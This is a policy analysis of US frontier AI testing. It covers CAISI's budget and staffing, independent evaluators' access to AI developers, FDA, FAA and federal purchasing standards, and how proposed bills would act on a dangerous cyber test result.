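The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It began in 1967 with ties to the Transportation Department. In 1975 Congress made the board fully independent, reasoning that it could not properly investigate accidents while it belonged to a department whose rules might have contributed to them.

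The National Transportation Safety Board is the best precedent for separating measurement from enforcement. It can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration as freely as it criticizes an airline, because it doesn't write the rules or approve the planes. It can also issue subpoenas and take possession of wreckage, so it doesn't depend on companies volunteering information. Congress could similarly give CAISI a legal right to test models without giving it the power to block them, whereas H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 pair an office that has no enforcement powers with voluntary access.

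The law also protects candor more narrowly than H.R. 9363 would. Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but regulators may act on what it learns. The board's experience suggests that investigators can do good work without H.R. 9363's broad ban on regulators using the findings.

Voluntary reports may need more protection. When the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential safety reporting system in 1975, many pilots didn't trust it because the same agency could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes names from them before sharing them. This supports the argument that people are more candid with an agency that can't punish them, at least about things only an insider would know, such as a near miss in a cockpit. An AI company's employees may know about near misses that no test would reveal.

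People can also ignore the board's good advice for decades. In 1970 it first recommended technology that automatically stops trains to prevent collisions. Congress required the technology on many lines in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020. The board's one tool against this kind of neglect is a requirement that the transportation secretary answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, though the secretary can still refuse them.

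The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes that have already happened, so everyone knows the danger was real. A tester who warns about an unreleased AI model is predicting a harm that may never happen, so the warning is easier to dismiss. The board also advises established regulators, while nobody yet has clear statutory authority to act on most of CAISI's findings. The board's independence has limits, since President Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025, before his term as a member ended.

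The precedents support separating measurement from promoters and secretive partners more strongly than they support separating it from enforcers. Still, lawsuits might discourage a tester that also enforces from correcting its mistakes, which is a good reason to keep the two jobs in different offices while AI tests remain so unsettled. CAISI could have a legal right to test models, and a separate Commerce office could have the power to block them. If CAISI reported a serious danger, the second office would have to respond in writing within perhaps 14 days and publish a version without classified details. For emergencies, it would also need the power to hold a release while it decided, because a developer could otherwise publish a model's weights before the response was due.

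## Money, staff and access to models

Either office would need staff who can run the tests and money to pay them. CAISI can currently spend at most $10 million a year, and Obernolte thinks it needs about ten times that. Five of the world's richest technology developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models.

### What Congress has provided

The $10 million figure comes from the statement that congressional negotiators attached to the fiscal 2026 spending law. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the statement gives NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the center.

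The administration asked for considerably more for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million. (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the new total as $28 million. Neither document explains why the starting figure is $11 million and not $10 million.)

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million. Part of that would go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so the increase for testing models could be small.

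Congress has not yet settled the amount. President Trump signed a stopgap law on September 2 (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). It extends current funding levels through December 11 (KFBK News Radio, 2026, *Trump Signs Stopgap Bill To Avert Government Shutdown*). At that rate, the center can spend about $2 million in the first 72 days of the fiscal year. Stopgap laws also normally bar agencies from starting new activities, so most of the planned expansion will probably have to wait.

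| Decision or proposal | Amount for the center | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Law; the stopgap continues it through December 11 |
| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Request to Congress |
| House committee's fiscal 2027 recommendation | Up to $15 million, including chip-security grants | Not yet law |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorization only; approved by one House committee |
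| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | Authorization only; discussion draft |
| Obernolte's estimate of need | Close to $100 million a year | Estimate |

H.R. 9363 would authorize less than the administration has requested. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to delay the bill over it. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount. The House often waives those rules, but the sponsors would do better to raise the authorized amount.

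The case for $100 million is weaker than it looks because the two estimates behind it are not independent. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports the figure in the draft that Obernolte wrote with Trahan, and FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports it as Obernolte's own estimate. Obernolte also told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. Kratsios has agreed that the center would benefit from more resources.

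The licensing office in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the Energy Department program in S. 2938 would start with no new funding.

### What the money would buy

NIST's request gives a rough idea of what AI testing costs. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 new positions, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles is for a biologist, so the center would probably still depend on other agencies for most of its expertise on pathogens.

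Pay and benefits account for about a third of the increase, or roughly $200,000 per full-time employee. Much of the rest is for contracts, equipment and communications. If the center divided its whole budget the same way, $20 million a year would support about 30 people and $100 million about 155. A larger center might spend a larger share on computing.

Some tests would use up a small budget quickly. An uplift trial with two groups of 200 people would cost $2 million at $5,000 per participant (an invented figure). That is a tenth of what H.R. 9363 would authorize for a year, and the trial would cover one model and one kind of danger.

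NIST expects the center to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal 2027 if it gets the increase and four if it doesn't. From 2029 it expects 12 with the increase and five without. The targets count only published reports, so they look low next to the more than 40 evaluations the center had completed by May 2026. They are useful to Congress because the center would visibly miss them if an administration told it to stop publishing. However, an administration could still meet them by having the center publish only on Chinese models.

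The request also sets aside $5 million of the increase for research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". This could mean judging how models answer political questions. That work would take staff away from testing for weapons and hacking risks, and revive fears of government influence over speech.

The center would grow while most of NIST shrank. The administration wants to cut the agency's budget by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress add for particular institutions. AI is the only program whose funding would increase. Fundamental and applied metrology would lose $53 million, biotechnology $20 million and cybersecurity $4.5 million. Gates and Szakal show that the House committee would restore much of the total, but would give NIST's laboratory programs slightly less than the administration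 would. The center could therefore end up with more AI testers but fewer colleagues who understand measurement or biology.

### Finding and keeping staff

NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026 but does not give a headcount for the center. At $200,000 each, $11 million would pay for 55 people if the center bought nothing else, so the center probably has well under 55 staff.

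A larger budget would not fill the jobs by itself. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million. The federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 probably explains part of the gap. NIST planned to spend more than its new appropriation the following year, so the money was not necessarily lost, but a year is a long delay in AI testing.

The turnover of directors must make hiring harder. Collin Burns, who lasted less than a week in April, had worked at Anthropic while the administration was in a dispute with the company. Sources told the Washington Post that officials forced him out for this reason, according to a Ukrainian account, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, then resigned after three months, which left the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head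 of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

If the account of Burns's removal is right, it also matters for the center's future hiring. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, so an expert deciding whether to join the center would now have to consider whether the administration might fall out with a former employer.

The center would also have difficulty matching industry pay. Most of the new technical jobs would pay about $144,000 or $169,000, while leading developers often advertise salaries above $300,000 for similar work, not counting any stock. NIST can hire some "critical technical experts" under special rules, but a cap limits how many the center could have. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too, conceding that the right number wasn't clear.

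S. 3952 would extend NIST's power to hire such experts through 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki. It would also set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government. Fellowships are a sensible way to get current expertise, since a university researcher may be willing to spend a year at the center but not a career. But research-security rules mostly guard against foreign influence, so Congress would need separate rules for fellows who test one developer's unreleased model and join a rival developer months later.

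### Is the British institute ten times larger?

SIIA, the trade group that endorsed S. 3952, said in the collection published by the Office of Senator Todd Young that the UK AI Security Institute has "10x more staff and 10x more funding". SIIA seems to be comparing it with NIST but must mean CAISI, because NIST as a whole is far larger than the British institute.

The funding claim is about right. In 2025 the institute's website listed its budget as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million. If Congress appropriated the $27 million that the administration has requested, the ratio would fall to a little over three.

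The staffing claim is harder to confirm. The British institute listed more than 100 technical staff in 2025. CAISI's budget could support at most 55 employees. If it had that many, the ratio would be about two to one. A ratio of ten to one would mean CAISI had only about ten technical staff. The actual ratio is probably somewhere in between.

Britain set up its institute without first passing a law, and the institute relies on developers' cooperation much as CAISI does. A testing body can therefore be well funded without a law, though the British institute has also had steadier political support. The two bodies already share some work, such as their assessment of Kimi K3. But American officials can't tell the British institute what to test next, and the institute can't replace American laboratories on classified nuclear questions.

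### What private evaluators obtained

CAISI's voluntary agreements give it access to unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed. In the fall of 2026, two developers gave private evaluators access to the companies themselves.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared these staff to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

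OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an evaluator to delay publication.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can answer questions that no test of a finished model can. One is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which matters because several of the bills address AI systems that improve themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with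 the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, since evidence of what speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the evidence secret, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material each reason covers.

The redactions matter because small differences in the estimated speed-up lead to large differences in predicted growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that the length of task a model can handle used to double every six months, which is fourfold growth in a year. If the pace were estimated to have doubled, the predicted growth would be 16-fold in a year. But it would be eightfold if the true speed-up were 1.5 times, and 64-fold if it were three times. An official deciding how soon to require new safeguards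 would want to know which of these the evidence supports, but without seeing the evidence, the official has to rely on METR's judgment.

METR's access was still useful. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator with access only to finished models would have struggled to make that criticism. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The public has too little evidence to judge between the two accounts of Anthropic's progress.

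A good remedy would be to give the full report to someone who doesn't work for the developer or the evaluator, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would do with licensed auditors' reports. For METR's work, CAISI could read the full evidence, check whether each redaction was necessary and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without revealing any research methods. Under H.R. 9363, however, the director could choose not to make such a statement.

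CAISI could also place its own staff inside the companies, if the companies agreed or Congress required it. Putting six evaluators at each of the five developers with testing agreements would take 30 people and cost about $6 million a year in pay and benefits, which H.R. 9363's $20 million could cover. But they would fill all but four of the new positions NIST has requested, which are also meant to expand other work.

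## How test results would govern safety-critical uses

Evaluators inside an AI company might find a serious fault months before anyone else does. The finding would protect a hospital patient or an airline passenger only if someone acted on it who had power over what the company sells or what the hospital buys. Regulators and buyers in medicine, aviation and electricity have based decisions on test results for decades, and AI products are starting to go through the same procedures.

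### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose a hospital is considering software that suggests drug doses, and testers find that it suggests a dangerous dose in 2 of every 1,000 orders (an invented figure). The hospital can't decide whether to buy the software from that number alone. Without a common written test method, it can't compare the software with a competitor's. Somebody also has to decide how many dangerous doses are too many, which depends partly on how often doctors make the same mistake. Then a law, a contract or the threat of a lawsuit has to attach a consequence to exceeding that limit.

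NIST's role ends with the test method. Federal policy makes much the same distinction in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the circular, standards for methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that depend on less objective factors, and each agency still decides how much risk is acceptable in its own field.

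### How a voluntary standard gains force

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible instead of writing their own, according to NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*. Agencies usually do this through incorporation by reference, which means naming an outside standard in a regulation. Companies covered by the regulation must then follow the standard, even though the organization that wrote it has no power over them.

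An agency can decline to use a standard that would be unlawful or impractical, and the circular defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover a standard that wouldn't meet the agency's needs. If the agency writes its own standard instead, it must send OMB its reasons through NIST.

The 1995 law's preference for voluntary consensus standards doesn't automatically extend to NIST's own AI guides. According to OMB, such a standard has to come from a process that is open to interested parties, lets no single interest dominate, resolves objections fairly and allows appeals. NIST invites comments on its AI guides but writes them itself, which probably doesn't meet those requirements. A regulator could still use the guides, but the law pushes agencies harder toward standards from bodies like the International Organization for Standardization. This is a practical argument for S. 3952, which would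 have the center contribute to consensus-based standards.

The process is also slow. A regulation can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency updates its rule. Under the circular, agencies are supposed to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner for reasons such as urgent safety matters or changes in technology. AI benchmarks stop being useful much faster, so agencies would do better to incorporate only the method for running and reporting a test, and leave the test questions to a body that can keep replacing them.

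Courts can give a standard force even if no agency enforces it. A negligence case usually depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is good evidence of what reasonable care required. But following common practice is not always a defense. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although few tugs carried radios at the time. A court might similarly find an AI developer careless for skipping a test that its competitors also skip.

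Crowell (2026), a law firm's client alert, warned that NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide to cybersecurity for organizations that use AI, could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Insurers could also encourage testing through their prices. If a hospital paid $400,000 a year to insure an untested dosing system and $250,000 to insure a tested one (both figures are invented), it would have a good reason to demand the test. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) claims that insurers increasingly use AI evaluation results.

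Congress could also decide how passing a test affects a developer's liability in court. It could create a safe harbor, which would protect the developer from a lawsuit, or let a jury weigh the result as evidence. As long as AI tests go out of date so quickly, treating the result as evidence seems better, because a safe harbor would leave injured people to cover their own losses when the test was poor.

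### Medicine: recognized standards and changing software

A 1997 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognize outside standards for use in its reviews of medical devices, according to the FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026). The maker of a sleep apnea machine, for example, can declare that it meets a recognized international standard for the basic safety of such equipment, which satisfies the part of the review that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary because the maker may prove safety another way, but few companies will want to develop their own tests when the FDA already accepts an existing standard.

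The February 2026 update to the list included AAMI CR515, which covers cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning. Arnett, writing in a hospital equipment trade publication, noted that hospitals could also ask about it when buying devices. The document can therefore influence hospitals' purchases as well as the regulator.

AI devices are harder to regulate than most because their makers often want to keep changing them. Yoo (2025) describes the FDA's August 2025 final guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

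This works fairly well for software that, say, looks for tumors in scans, because the maker knows roughly what the next version will do. It works less well for generative AI, which can answer almost any question. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, asking for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterward (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the approach "competency-based".

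Under the FDA's discussion paper, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A program that explains a cholesterol result to a patient would rank low on both, while one that orders drugs in intensive care would rank high. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. The discussion paper is not binding, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, so device makers may wait some time for firm expectations.

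### Aviation: when testing alone can't be enough

The FAA also relies on outside standards. It accepts DO-178C, which the nonprofit RTCA developed with its European counterpart, as one way to meet its regulations for airborne software. Manufacturers assign each piece of software to one of five levels based on what would happen if it failed. The number of objectives the software must meet ranges from zero, if its failure would not affect safety, to 71, if its failure could cause a crash.

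Most of the objectives concern how engineers write and check the software, because nobody could run enough tests to prove it safe. The FAA generally expects any failure that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, just as it takes 300 runs without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate. A single aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised all of it.

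A neural network doesn't fit this method. Its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet". In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA planned to proceed gradually, rely on industry standards and distinguish systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. Under this approach, a language model might help mechanics search repair manuals long before it could control an aircraft.

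Aviation is an awkward precedent for requiring AI models to pass a government test before release. The FAA can approve software mainly because it can review how engineers built the software. Testers of a frontier model mostly see what the model does, which is much weaker evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

Power and water companies also use software that can endanger people, but no federal agency generally approves that software before they buy it. NIST is preparing advice for them in a profile that would apply its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure, according to Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (April 7, 2026). The sectors include energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

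The profile would help operators choose safety practices and tell suppliers what they need. Sheh and Stanley's examples include a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside those it was tested in, and an optimization system that alerts its human supervisors as its performance declines. They also list requirements that are stringent in this field, including fail-safe operation and deterministic behavior (the same input always produces the same output).

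Language models don't normally behave deterministically, so a strict profile might lead operators to use narrower AI or to surround a language model with conventional software that can overrule it. The profile will need to distinguish between uses, because these precautions would be sensible for a program that opens circuit breakers but excessive for one that drafts maintenance reports.

NIST appears not to have published a full draft of the profile by early December 2026, and the profile is meant as guidance. The electricity industry shows how such guidance could become binding. Reliability standards for the power grid were voluntary until a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable. An industry-based organization still drafts them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and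 a company that breaks them can face large fines.

### Federal purchasing

The government can impose conditions on its suppliers much faster than it can regulate an industry. In December 2025, OMB issued a memo on buying language models. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, the memo directs agencies to obtain scores on tests of accuracy and bias, along with model or system cards, which describe how a developer trained a model and reduced its risks. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years.

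The memo excludes national security systems and models acquired under free, open-source licenses, as Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. The memo also lets vendors evaluate themselves, which Hickok (2026) criticized in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. An agency that compares two vendors' scores may be comparing results from different prompts and test conditions.

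The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has gone further with a new AI clause that took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a language model for safety, truthfulness, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend the model's use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that substantially weakens the model's safeguards or performance.

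The clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, but generally not AI that contractors use only internally. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its regulations before formal rulemaking, so a later administrator could withdraw it.

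This may be the most direct way for a NIST measurement to have consequences at present. CAISI already has an agreement to support GSA's evaluations. If CAISI found that a model's safeguards had failed, an agency with the clause in its contract could stop using the model that day without a new law, but it could not stop anyone else from using it.

Purchasing rules also reflect the priorities of whoever writes them. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's October guidance to its buyers supports the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". An agency could follow such guidance closely and still learn very little about whether a model is safe to connect to a power plant.

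A bill from Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn and Don Beyer would make agencies follow NIST's risk framework, including when they buy AI, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. The framework would be hard to enforce as a purchasing rule because it sets no passing scores, and a bipartisan House task force concluded in 2024 that the framework "is not a standards document". A contract could require a vendor to manage its risks, but the agency would still need a specific test to tell whether the vendor had succeeded.

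### Testing a model and testing the system built on it

Benchmarks usually test a general model, but a hospital deploys a system that may combine the model with patient records, other software and the people who use it. That system can be much safer or much more dangerous than the model alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model calculates the wrong dose in 2% of benchmark cases. A hospital adds a program that checks each dose against the patient's weight and catches 90% of the model's mistakes. In 10,000 orders, the model would make 200 mistakes and 20 would get past the check, a tenth of the number expected from the benchmark alone.

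Then the hospital discovers that 3% of its records give the patient's weight in pounds, while the software reads every weight as kilograms. For those patients, the model calculates correctly from the wrong weight and suggests a dose about 2.2 times the correct one. The checking program approves the dose because it uses the same wrong weight. About 300 more bad orders get through, bringing the total to roughly 320. No test of the model alone, however long, would have revealed this problem.

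NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the August draft on building custom evaluations, is meant for this kind of problem. The hospital could run the system on a sample of its own records and measure how many bad orders get past the check, which would probably expose the mistake with the units. But every hospital would have to do some of this work itself, and a small one may not have the staff.

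System tests can't replace model tests, either. A hospital's chatbot may refuse to discuss pathogens because the hospital has instructed it to discuss only appointments. That instruction wouldn't restrain someone who stole the underlying model, so officials who worry about weapons still need to test the model alone.

Updates connect the two kinds of test because hundreds of products may rely on the same general model, and one change by its developer could introduce a fault into all of them at once. Hospitals should copy GSA's seven-day notice or, better, require notice before a change is made. A device maker with an FDA-approved change plan has the same problem if it doesn't control the model inside its product.

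### OpenAI's blueprint and the order of construction

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), OpenAI proposed a federal system that would combine compulsory tests with a purchasing rule. Congress would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would get classified computers, faster hiring and experts from other agencies. Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

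CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine the largest developers periodically, giving priority to how far AI had begun to improve itself.

The stricter purchasing rule would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a "recognized safety evaluation", and from buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. OpenAI wants these evaluations to cover systems "as deployed", with their safeguards. Testing deployed systems suits an agency buying a chatbot, for the same reasons it suits a hospital, but it would be a poor way to judge what a stolen model could do. The rule would also favor companies whose models CAISI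 already tests, including OpenAI.

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reply for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the blueprint's steps depend on earlier ones that are missing. The evaluations, audits and purchasing rule all require test methods and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. Congress could displace state laws in a day, but building the federal tests meant to replace them might take years, and the country could have neither in the meantime.

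The history of cyber incident reporting supports this worry. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Khan notes that four years later, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident. The term "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's blueprint could take as long to define.

The blueprint already addresses some of this criticism. It would delay compulsory evaluations until CAISI was ready, and would override state laws only once the federal framework was "in place". But a framework could formally be in place long before it works. Congress could solve this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had published its methods and completed several evaluations using them.

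The missed-deadline rule is harder to defend. If CAISI could evaluate 10 models a year and developers submitted 20, half could go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That seems better, since it would still prevent CAISI from blocking a model by doing nothing.

Khan considers the purchasing rule one of the more enforceable parts because the government controls its own contracts. The rule still needs a recognized evaluation that smaller developers can get. Otherwise agencies would have to buy from a short list of large companies. Khan also notes that the government could assess frontier developers itself, since there are only about five, instead of waiting for a private assessment industry to grow.

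Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed testing modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This proposal would stop some releases that OpenAI's plan would allow. It would also depend even more on the missing test methods, because a wrong result could keep a useful model off the market.

### The same cyber result under four sets of rules

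Suppose each bill is already law, and a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, most of it spent on AI, plans to release a closed model in three weeks. In a test on a simulated electric utility, the model takes control of the equipment in 6 of 10 attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even one success shows that the model can do it.

| Rules | Who learns of the result | Who can act on it |
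|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | The developer and CAISI, if the developer volunteered the model | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The developer and the under secretary at the same time; the public up to 30 days later | The developer; the commerce secretary, if the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer and government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary, but only in an emergency for the first 18 months |
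| June order | The developer and the security agencies, if the developer takes part | The developer and its trusted partners; officials only through other laws |

Under S. 3952, CAISI could test a model before release only if the developer volunteered it. Otherwise, CAISI could test only the public version. If the developer volunteered the model but marked its material confidential, CAISI could publish only anonymous, aggregated results. A power company might then never learn that a published warning applied to a model its attackers would soon have.

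Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would be told immediately, but the Act's timetable fits this case poorly. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the auditor's report and the auditor seven more to judge the response, which would take up the whole three weeks. The public version of the report might not appear until nine days after the release. The commerce secretary could suspend the model sooner if the auditor declared the danger imminent, but a careful auditor could hesitate to declare that. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revision would help in this case.

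The SAFE AI Act would give the government the best chance of acting in time. Evaluators would test the model before the developer's staff started using it, so they might have the result well before the last three weeks. But during the first 18 months, the secretary could block the release only by treating the result as an emergency.

The June order is the only one of the four in force today. A developer that took part would give the government access to the model before sharing it with trusted partners, which could include power companies. The public would probably hear nothing, and officials could not use the order to stop the release, though they might use export controls, as they did with Anthropic's models in June.

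Yet the order gives defenders a head start, which the three bills don't emphasize. Any of the bills could add a duty to warn the operators at risk, without details of the attack, so that a power company could at least disconnect vulnerable equipment. Officials could send such a warning within days, even while still debating whether the model was safe enough to release.
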